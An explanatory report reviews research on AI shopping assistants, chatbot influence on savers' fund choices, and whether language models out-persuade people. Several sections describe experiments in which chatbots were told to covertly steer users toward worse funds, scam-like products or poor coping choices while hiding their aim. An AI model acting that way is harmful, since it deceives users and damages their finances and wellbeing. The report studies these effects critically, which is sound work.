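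Turning more shoppers into buyers could reduce savings more than charging slightly higher prices. Buying an extra $20 gadget adds far more to a household's spending than paying €12 instead of €11 for a T-shirt, unless the household cuts back elsewhere or would have bought the gadget from another shop anyway.

Fang and colleagues looked for signs of regret in customers' returns over the following year and in their ratings, and found that neither got worse. Returns fell by 3.9% for customers who saw AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% for those in the push-message trial, and the chatbot's customers gave slightly more four- and five-star ratings. If the chatbot had made false claims to close sales, one would expect more returns and angrier reviews.

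Returns and ratings are still weak tests of whether people spent their money wisely. In the four trials that followed customers, the average buyer spent between about $12 and $27, and sending a $12 item back across a border may not be worth the trouble. Only some customers leave ratings, and they rate the product rather than their decision to buy it, so someone might give five stars to a phone case they didn't need.

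### Better information or better persuasion

The trials can't separate the effect of helpful information from that of persuasion. A chatbot adds one sale whether it correctly explains which cable fits a camera or talks the customer into an unnecessary cable. Transcripts might have shown which was more common, but the platform withheld them to protect customers' privacy and its own confidential information. Better search is hard to describe as persuasion, since it mainly changes which products appear. Chatbots, descriptions and push messages could have increased sales by informing or persuading customers, or by attracting attention because they were new.

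Less experienced customers responded more. Sales rose significantly among people whose spending on the platform in the previous 30 days was below the median, while the effects on heavier spenders were smaller and not statistically significant. Fang and colleagues say the first group benefited more, and suggest that newcomers have more trouble finding and judging products. That is plausible, but newcomers may also be easier to persuade. The sales figures would fit either explanation, so they don't show whether these customers were better off.

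Of the researchers, Fang and Yuan consulted for the platform during the project and Zhang was an employee, while Donati and Sarvary declared no conflict of interest. Managers also chose where to try AI partly by where they expected it to succeed, so the results may be better than AI would typically achieve. The paper does include the failed Google trial, which is somewhat reassuring. The AI models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those available in late 2026. Newer models might sell more, but they can't add much just by answering questions if a shop's staff already answer them well.

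A small experiment at the University of California, San Diego, shows more directly how misleading text can sell a product. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had 70 people read either original customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM-written summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, although the paper's abstract reports it as "32% more likely".

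Alessa and colleagues deliberately picked summaries that got the review wrong. They told the paper's reviewers that each original review was neutral or negative and each summary was positive. The result therefore shows the effect a serious error can have, rather than the effect of an average summary. Even with these errors, the price people said they would pay rose by only 4.5%, and they were spending imaginary money.

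Errors of this kind seem to be uncommon. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Each model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary about 4% of the time. They more often made a positive review neutral or negative, in about 7% of cases for three models and 23% for the fourth. On those figures, AI summaries could just as well reduce sales as increase them. However, the models were small or old and summarised one review at a time, whereas a shop usually summarises hundreds together. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) describes the opposite bias, towards overly positive summaries of consumer reviews.

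### Five dollars a year

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI with positive results together added between $4.63 and $5.18 in sales per customer each year. They scaled the increase in each trial proportionally to a full year, so the chatbot's $0.27 over two months became $1.64. The same method gave $2.63 for search, $0.54 for product descriptions and up to $0.37 for push messages.

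Search, which is the least like persuasion, therefore accounts for more than half of the total. The search figure is also very uncertain. Its confidence interval, multiplied in the same way, runs from about 13 cents to $5.13 a year.

Some of the assumptions probably make the total too high. One is that a typical customer asks the chatbot a question every two months, although many people may never ask one. Another is that the gain from three badly served languages applies to everyone. The total also includes push messages, even though their effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the other hand, the estimate covers only four of the more than 60 ways the platform was using AI by 2025. Five dollars is best taken as a rough estimate.

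For a company with 100 million customers, an extra $5 a year from each is $500 million. That would be a large commercial success, but it is only about ten cents a week per customer. If two adults in a household with $10,000 in savings each spent the extra $5 and cut back on nothing else, they would use up 0.1% of those savings in a year. If the true figure were twenty times higher, they would use up 2%. Unlike a fraud victim, they would also have the goods they paid for.

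No customer in the chatbot trial spent more than $517 over the two months, and half of the buyers spent less than $19, so there is little sign that the average of $5 includes a few people who spent thousands. But trials can easily miss rare, severe losses, and the researchers did not look at anyone's debts or savings.

### New spending or another shop's sale

Even the $5 may not be extra spending for the household. If a customer asks about a lamp and gets no reply, she may buy one from a competitor that does reply. If a chatbot answers her, the platform gets the sale, but she spends about the same. This is especially likely in the trial with the largest gain, which compared the chatbot with no service.

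Customers may also have bought things sooner than they otherwise would have. The search trial followed each language for nine days, the description trial lasted a week, and the analysis of push messages covers a single day. In periods that short, a purchase that would otherwise have been made the following month counts as extra spending, and scaling the result up to a year multiplies the error.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the increase in sales was growth in total spending. They checked whether customers bought less elsewhere on the same platform, for example by looking at products outside the description trial, and found no significant change. So the AI doesn't seem to have just shifted spending from elsewhere on the platform. They had no data on other shops, and they couldn't publish the tables for these checks because the platform considered the data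 commercially sensitive.

Amazon has announced much larger gains from its shopping assistant, Rufus, which it replaced with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Modern Retail (2026) reports the company's claim that 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025 and that it helped bring in nearly $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales". That is about $40 per user, or eight times the estimate from the cross-border platform. Amazon also says customers who use the assistant are over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said American users spend 40% more per order than non-users, according to Retail Dive (2026).

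The last two figures compare people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't, and the users may already have been closer to buying. People may also be more inclined to ask for help with expensive purchases than with cheap ones. The sales figure is supposed to count only purchases that would not otherwise have happened, but ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) notes that an earlier version relied on seven-day rolling attribution, which normally means crediting the assistant with purchases made within a week of using it. Unless Amazon also compared those customers with similar people who had no access to the assistant, this method can't show which purchases were extra. The cross-border trials, which used random assignment, found no increase in spending per buyer.

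### Shoppers sent by ChatGPT

General-purpose assistants also send people to shops. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) found nothing like the advantage over ordinary search that marketing firms have claimed for these visits. One firm reported that 15.9% of visits from AI assistants ended in a purchase, compared with 1.8% of visits from ordinary search. The study used data from 973 shopping sites with combined revenue of $20 billion, covering August 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT's links to shops were unpaid.

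After adjusting for differences between websites, devices and months, the researchers found that visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media advertisements, but less likely than visitors from every other source. The odds of a purchase were about 13% higher for visitors from unpaid search results than for visitors from ChatGPT, and 86% higher for visitors from affiliate links, where a shop pays commission to whoever sent the customer. ChatGPT's visitors became more likely to buy over the year, but their average order value fell, so revenue per visit grew only moderately.

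In the last six months of the data, visitors from ChatGPT accounted for about $6 million of the sites' $11.5 billion in revenue, or roughly 0.05%. Even if all of that had been new spending, it would have barely changed the total.

This comparison is descriptive, since shoppers weren't randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. It also credits each sale to the last link the buyer clicked. If someone discusses espresso machines with ChatGPT for an hour and then finds the shop through Google, the sale is credited to Google, so the figures probably understate ChatGPT's influence. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data but had no role in designing the study or interpreting the results.

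ChatGPT did better on websites selling complicated things, including vehicles, business services and finance, where its visitors were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search or email. Kaiser and Schulze treat this result as exploratory because what counts as a purchase varies between these industries. The result fits the idea that people rely more on a chatbot when a decision is hard to make alone, which is also when a mistake tends to cost more. Since their data ended, AI companies have introduced checkout inside the chat and announced paid advertising in ChatGPT. Either could change how much people buy and whose interests the recommendations serve.

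## Can a chatbot talk savers into worse financial choices?

A chatbot instructed to promote a worse investment can lead more savers to choose it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked savers to choose between two funds, one of which always paid less. About 64% chose the better fund without help, compared with 87% when a chatbot promoted it and 34% when the same chatbot promoted the worse one. However, the mistake cost most savers only a few per cent of their fund, and the chatbot could not change how much they invested.

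Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to find investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Bad investment advice can shrink a household's savings even if the household doesn't spend any of the money.

### Two funds that track the same index

Most investment choices are hard to judge as right or wrong, because a cautious person may sensibly accept a lower return for less risk. The researchers avoided this problem by using a dominated choice, an option that leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative would, whatever happens.

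The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as savers and the rest as advisers or banks. Each saver received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Savers first chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The remainder went into an account that paid no interest. Each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

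Savers then saw the exact fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the fund's final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. There seemed to be a trade-off, since each provider had one lower fee.

Suppose a saver invests x units each period, the purchase fee is β and the final fee is α. Only x − β reaches the fund each time, and the saver keeps a share of 1 − α at the end. The fund therefore pays out

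(x − β)(1 − α) × G

where G depends only on how the index moved over the six periods. Since G is the same for both providers, it can't affect which of them is better. Provider A pays more when

(x − 2) × 0.91 > (x − 6) × 0.97

Multiplying out gives 0.91x − 1.82 > 0.97x − 5.82, which simplifies to 4 > 0.06x, or x < 66.7. So provider A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units per period, and provider B for anyone investing 67 or more.

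For a saver who invests 100, the part of the formula before G is 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 with B. For a saver who invests 45, it is 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 with B. The ranking changes because B's purchase fee of 6 units is 6% of 100 but more than 13% of 45.

### How far the advice moved people

The chatbot used GPT-5 mini, a small, fast OpenAI model, and was given the fees and the amount each saver was investing. The researchers randomly chose a provider for it to promote and told it to "subtly steer" undecided savers toward that provider without revealing that it was doing so. They gave it no arguments or persuasion tactics. It could write at most three short sentences per answer and do only simple calculations that the saver asked for. Savers had to send one to ten messages, and most commonly sent one.

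When the researchers asked the model in neutral terms to pick the better provider in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time.

For some savers, this chatbot was introduced neutrally as an AI adviser. Others were told that it came from their bank. A third group chatted with another participant, who would earn £2.50 if the saver chose a particular provider. In a smaller, exploratory part of the experiment, the human advisers were people registered as financial advisers on Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit participants.

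Among the 300 savers who had no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table shows the equivalent figures for those who had advice.

| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
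| Professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The last column is the most reliable measure of influence, because the researchers randomly assigned which provider each adviser promoted. Comparisons between rows, or with the unadvised savers, are a little less reliable because the researchers ran the different versions on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region of origin. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the main results.

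The bank's chatbot beat the lay advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The evidence that AI beat the professionals is much weaker. Only 200 savers talked to a professional, about 100 for each fund. Among savers steered towards the worse fund, 34.8% of those who talked to either chatbot resisted, compared with 38.4% of those who talked to a professional, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbots' lead when promoting the better fund was only marginally significant. The professionals were also typing to strangers for a £2.50 bonus, whereas in practice an adviser may have known the client for years.

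The transcripts offer some clues to why the chatbots did better than people overall. Chatbots and people both usually made a clear recommendation and argued from the fees, but the chatbots stuck to that argument more consistently. In 47 conversations, lay advisers talked about returns or performance, although both funds tracked the same index. GPT-5 mini also rated the chatbots' side of the conversations as more persuasive, averaging 6.2 out of 9 against 4.7 for people. The chatbots' text came from GPT-5 mini too, which might bias the scores, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced similar results. The ratings accounted statistically for much of the chatbots' advantage. But savers knew whether their adviser was an AI, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of what the adviser wrote.

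Savers were only a little less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse fund than when it promoted the better one. Their average ratings were 3.75 and 4.08 on a five-point scale, so a bank that waited for complaints could easily miss the bad advice.

### Telling savers about the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected savers to trust the chatbot less if its owner stood to gain from their decision. So they told savers in the bank version that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which provider the saver chose. This disclosure made no measurable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these savers still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those not told about a bank. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points fewer savers choosing the better fund to 9 points more, so the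 disclosure might have helped a little, but it didn't remove most of the chatbot's influence.

The disclosure didn't tell savers how large the bonus was or which provider would trigger it. A saver who took it seriously could have ignored the chatbot and decided alone, with roughly a 64% chance of being right. But the disclosure gave no particular reason to doubt the chatbot's recommendation, since the bank might equally have been paid for the better fund.

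A more specific statement, such as "your bank earns £2.50 if you choose provider A", might work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment gives this some support, since showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. However, the eBook shoppers saw which products were sponsored and mostly followed the chatbot anyway. How much a precise warning would help savers is still unknown.

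The human advisers' clients got the same vague warning, but the lay advisers still had a large effect. No group had human advisers with an undisclosed interest, so the experiment can't show whether people discount advice from a conflicted human more than advice from a conflicted chatbot.

In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align the advice with customers' interests and audit it. The paper suggests that if two available products offer equivalent benefits, and one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the inferior one unless it can document a reason specific to the client. This check seems a better safeguard than a vague warning because it doesn't depend on the saver spotting the problem. But it would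 catch only clear cases, and most real funds differ in more than their fees.

### People who chose well alone

The chatbot also misled people who would probably have chosen correctly without it. Among savers who invested at least 67 units per period, 87.7% of those without advice chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, about 48% chose the better one. Lay advisers did less damage, and 70.5% of their clients still chose the better fund.

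Only 28.1% of savers who invested less than this chose the better fund on their own. Good advice raised that share to 74.4% when it came from the neutral chatbot and 85.6% when it came from the bank's. Bad advice could harm fewer of these savers, because most would have made the mistake anyway.

People who invested larger amounts also scored higher on average in a test of financial literacy. The University of Bayreuth therefore presents the result as evidence that AI can talk financially capable people out of good decisions. That may be true, but the larger investors' good choices without advice may not reflect financial skill. Without advice, about 88% of the larger investors and 72% of the smaller ones chose provider B. Many people in both groups may simply have picked it for its lower percentage fee, although it was the right choice only for large investments. Greubel and colleagues also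 mention this possibility.

If so, the people the chatbot misled had often picked the better fund using a rule of thumb that happened to work, not by careful calculation. They still ended up with the worse fund, but the result doesn't show that people who had worked out both payouts would have been as easy to mislead.

### What the mistake cost

A saver who chose the wrong provider lost about 2.2% of the fund when investing 100 units per period and about 3.3% when investing 45. The loss reached 26% at the minimum investment of 15 units, because B's purchase fee took a large share of each contribution.

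These losses were tiny in money terms. With average returns, the wrong choice cost a saver who invested 100 units about 22 units in total, worth less than 6 pence. The bank's bonus was more than 40 times as large. Few people would check a chatbot's advice with a calculator to save 6 pence, but they might be more careful with a pension.

On the other hand, real funds usually charge a percentage every year, so a difference in fees that looks trivial when someone chooses a fund adds up. If someone invests £10,000 for 30 years in a fund that grows by 4.8% a year after fees, they end up with about £40,800. If an otherwise identical fund charges half a percentage point more, so that it grows by 4.3% a year, they end up with about £35,400, which is over £5,000 less.

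The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot can persuade people to invest more of their money or take it out of a savings account. Savers fixed the amount before they saw any advice and couldn't change it afterwards. The researchers designed it this way because the better provider depended on the amount. Savers also had to choose one of the two funds immediately.

### A safe fund, a risky fund and a $1 bonus

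Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot could change how people divided money between a safe fund and a risky one. The test was part of a project of nine studies, with 10,101 participants in total, that covered finance, health and public policy in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot was Google's own Gemini 3 Pro.

The 3,309 people in the finance studies believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided a hypothetical $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between two invented funds, aiming to make the most profit over five years. In the British and American versions, the safer fund invested in 500 of the world's largest companies and might gain about 8% in a good year or lose about 2% in a bad one. The riskier fund invested in young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.

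About two thirds of participants then discussed the decision with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of moving money into one of the funds. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave the other the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent information. The remaining participants, the control group, turned over cards with three arguments for one fund and three against the other. Everyone then divided the money again.

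The table shows what they did. The figures in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much more into the fund they already preferred | 16.8% | 41.7% (3.53) | 49.1% (4.76) |
| Switched their preference to the promoted fund | 35.2% | 62.3% (3.05) | 65.1% (3.44) |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% (1.16) | 19.7% (1.20) |
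| Invested some of a real bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% (1.38) | 62.3% (1.52) |

The first row covers people who were initially neutral or preferred the promoted fund, and counts those who moved at least half their remaining money into their preferred fund. The second row covers people who initially preferred the other fund. All the differences from the cards are statistically significant except those for consulting an adviser.

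The chatbots had strong effects on the hypothetical allocation and a smaller effect on real money. To measure the latter, the researchers gave participants a bonus of $1, £1 or ₹60, which they could keep or invest in the allocation they had just chosen. The researchers said they would test that allocation against historical market data. The bonus would double if the return was above 5%, halve if the loss was greater than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. The researchers did not run the test, as they explained at the end. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of participants who invested the bonus by 8 to 10 percentage points.

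Investing the bonus was not obviously a bad decision. Even with an equal chance of doubling or halving, a dollar would be worth $1.25 on average. For someone who had put everything into the safer fund, the bonus would double in a typical good year and stay the same in a typical bad one. The measure also counted everyone who invested the bonus, whether their allocation was safe or risky. So the chatbots made people more willing to invest a small amount of money in their chosen allocation, but the study doesn't show that the chatbots made people poorer or more reckless.

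Participants were largely unaware that the chatbot was pursuing its own goal. They rated both versions about 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

### Health, politics and differences between countries

The health studies offered people a choice of two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The chatbots did little better than the cards, and the chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse at strengthening existing preferences (odds ratio 0.73). Neither chatbot significantly increased the number of people who gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the policy studies, both chatbots changed opinions more than the cards did and increased the odds of signing a petition by 25% to 34%, but had no significant effect on donations.

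The manipulative chatbot's odds ratio against the cards was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, mainly because the health cards were much more persuasive. Among people who started out neutral or in agreement, 58% strengthened their preference after reading the cards in the health studies, compared with only 17% in finance. The chatbot's own figure was higher in health (59%) than in finance (49%), so the odds ratios don't show that AI is especially good at manipulating people about money. The health cards were reviews from supposed users, while the finance cards gave the views of analysts.

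Results also varied by country. In finance, Indian participants differed significantly from both British and American participants on three of the four outcomes, and only from Americans on the fourth, switching funds. British and American participants differed significantly from each other only in how often they invested the bonus. These tests combined people who used a chatbot with those who saw the cards, so they show that the groups behaved differently in the task as a whole, but not whether one nationality was easier for AI to manipulate. The Indian studies also used different funds and a different bonus. Still, a safety test in Britain or America may be a poor guide to how a chatbot will affect people in India.

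### Manipulative phrases did not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues also used another LLM to label the chatbots' responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations. The chatbot instructed to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, and the version without those instructions still used at least one in 8.8%.

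The manipulative version used cues over three times as often but did not do significantly better on any of the four policy outcomes. In finance, it did better only at strengthening existing preferences. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information.

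These are only correlations, and a chatbot might use guilt because someone is already resisting. The labelling model was also 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on borderline ones. Still, the comparison between the two versions doesn't depend on the labels, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version. It suggests that removing manipulative instructions would do little to protect people if the chatbot still had a hidden goal.

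### When the assistant wants the wrong product

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with results in the same direction. In it, 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. One was meant to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

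The financial decisions were all purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for buying clothes. Participants saw a description of a customer's needs and budget, with four unbranded options. One option suited the customer. Another resembled a scam: it had an attractive price and few or no reviews, and was available only by pre-order. A third had more features than the customer needed and was over budget. The fourth was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

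The manipulative assistants could earn 100 points for persuading the participant to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. They also had the participant's results on a short personality test. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

In the financial scenarios, people who used the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for people who used the helpful assistant. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 62.3% and 35.8%. The rate was 59.6% for the manipulative assistant that also used psychological tactics, so Sabour and colleagues found no sign that the tactics made more people switch, although people who used that assistant changed their ratings of the options somewhat more. The tactics may also have made the assistant's hidden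 motive easier to notice. When asked for general feedback, 28.9% of participants in the financial scenarios who had used that assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative assistant and nobody for the helpful one.

Other participants discussed emotional problems, such as low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Their harmful options were bad ways of coping, including withdrawing from the situation and blaming oneself. People switched to one of these in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% with the helpful one.

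Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial setting and the reliance on people's own ratings limit their findings. Each group also had only about 40 people, who made imaginary purchases for a fictional customer. Someone who gives a bad product a higher score might still hesitate to pay for it. The experiment also rewarded the assistants for steering people towards harm, which is a harsher test than rewarding them for selling a shop's own products.

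Together with the Bayreuth and DeepMind results, though, it suggests that a company would not need expertise in psychology to steer its customers. In all three experiments, a chatbot given a hidden goal, without instructions on how to persuade people, had a substantial effect on their financial choices.

### Withdrawals from real savings

None of the three experiments involved participants' actual bank balances or measured whether people took money out of their savings. The Bayreuth savers invested money from the researchers, the DeepMind participants divided an imaginary sum and then risked a dollar or less, and Sabour's participants spent nothing.

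We can't assume these effects would be the same size for a life's savings, because people may check advice more carefully before moving £20,000. But in ordinary life, people can also use the same assistant for months and tell it about their income, debts and worries, which none of these participants had time to do.

A bank could get closer to an answer without deliberately misleading anyone. It could randomly offer customers either an assistant that recommends the bank's own products or one that compares the whole market, then track their withdrawals, fees and balances for a year. The data would need to include accounts at other banks, because a customer who moves £5,000 to a competitor has not spent it.

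## Are language models more persuasive than people, and does tailoring the message help?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. Newer experiments, in which people chat live with either a model or a skilled human, found the model clearly more persuasive. These results can both be right, because most comparisons in the meta-analysis used single written messages and many used old models. In the largest experiments, tailoring messages to the recipient has so far made them only slightly more persuasive.

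### An average of zero

A meta-analysis published in December 2025 pooled the results of 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a correction for small samples. A positive g here means the LLM was more persuasive, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

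The pooled effect size (g) was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, LLMs would have an average advantage of half a point, with plausible values from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of LLMs.

That interval describes the average, not individual studies, whose results varied a good deal. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average would also be zero if LLMs were much more persuasive than people in half of the studies and less persuasive by the same margin in the other half.

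The researchers tested whether the variation between studies could be explained by the model, the topic, or whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None of these made a significant difference by itself. Together, they accounted for 82% of the variation, and LLMs did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49. But this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, so it could fit well by chance, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive relative to people than the much more capable GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All five comparisons involving GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all three involving Claude used conversations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model's age from the effect of the format.

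The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour, and none involved buying anything.

### Contests against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the only comparison that measured behaviour. The experiment paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either one of 354 other participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they had argued for.

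When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a person did the persuading. The gap was widest for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35.4% when a person did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Misleading arguments from a person lowered this to 62.4%, and misleading arguments from Claude lowered it to 55.1%, a drop about twice as large.

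AI's lead over people depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers, where its lead was 6.5 percentage points. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those in the first experiment.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by roughly one point per question. Some quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed Claude less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. This suggests people may learn to discount an assistant they catch giving bad advice, although a wrong quiz answer is probably easier to catch than an unnecessarily expensive fund.

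*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports three experiments with much harder contests, run from October 2025 to May 2026. Participants discussed a UK policy question by text with either a person or a recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The table gives each group's effect on opinion, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral.

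| Human persuaders | Number of people | Basic hourly pay | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

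Everyone in the table could also win a bonus, which was up to £1,000 for every group except the first. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy questions themselves. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. In the main analysis, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI.

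The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly their length and speed. Under those limits, it did as well as the debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

A fourth experiment involved real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage can extend to money, but the experiment only tested what people did with a pound they had just received.

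The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment got a new £1 to divide, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Fading matters less to a seller than to a political campaign, because the effect only has to last until the customer pays.

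All these persuaders were strangers communicating by text, which suits an LLM. The researchers say that experienced salespeople, or someone the buyer already trusts, might do better than the people they tested. The evidence from commerce is more mixed, since chatbots did not clearly beat the shopping site's support staff or the professional advisers in the fund experiment.

### How both findings can be right

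The format probably explains part of this. Someone writing a single leaflet or advertisement can spend an hour on it, so an LLM's speed gives it no advantage with the reader. In a live chat, a person has to think and type while the other side waits, whereas an LLM can produce a screenful of text immediately. When the AI was slowed down, it tied with the debaters, which fits this explanation.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with GPT-4 or with each other. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. When neither side had personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

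LLMs also seem to be more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation changed opinions more than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The first result comes from a much larger project, so it is probably the better guide. Neither study tested whether human persuaders gain as much from conversation as LLMs do.

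Model age probably matters too, since nearly half of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants fundraising posts of up to 280 characters and let them share a 10-cent bonus among the charities. Even at that length, posts by GPT-4.5, a newer model, raised slightly more than posts by people. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in one experiment and lay writers with a financial incentive in the other.

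The choice of human opponents affects the result too. In the policy conversations, the AI's lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 4.6 over elite debaters. But the choice of opponents can't explain why the newer contests favour AI, because their human persuaders were unusually skilled and well paid, which should have narrowed the gap.

### Facts, training and size

To find out what makes an LLM persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and counted the factual claims the models made. Conversations with more claims changed opinions more.

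The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values, or drawing out their own experiences as some political canvassers do, worked less well than that basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims also statistically accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the versions the researchers tested.

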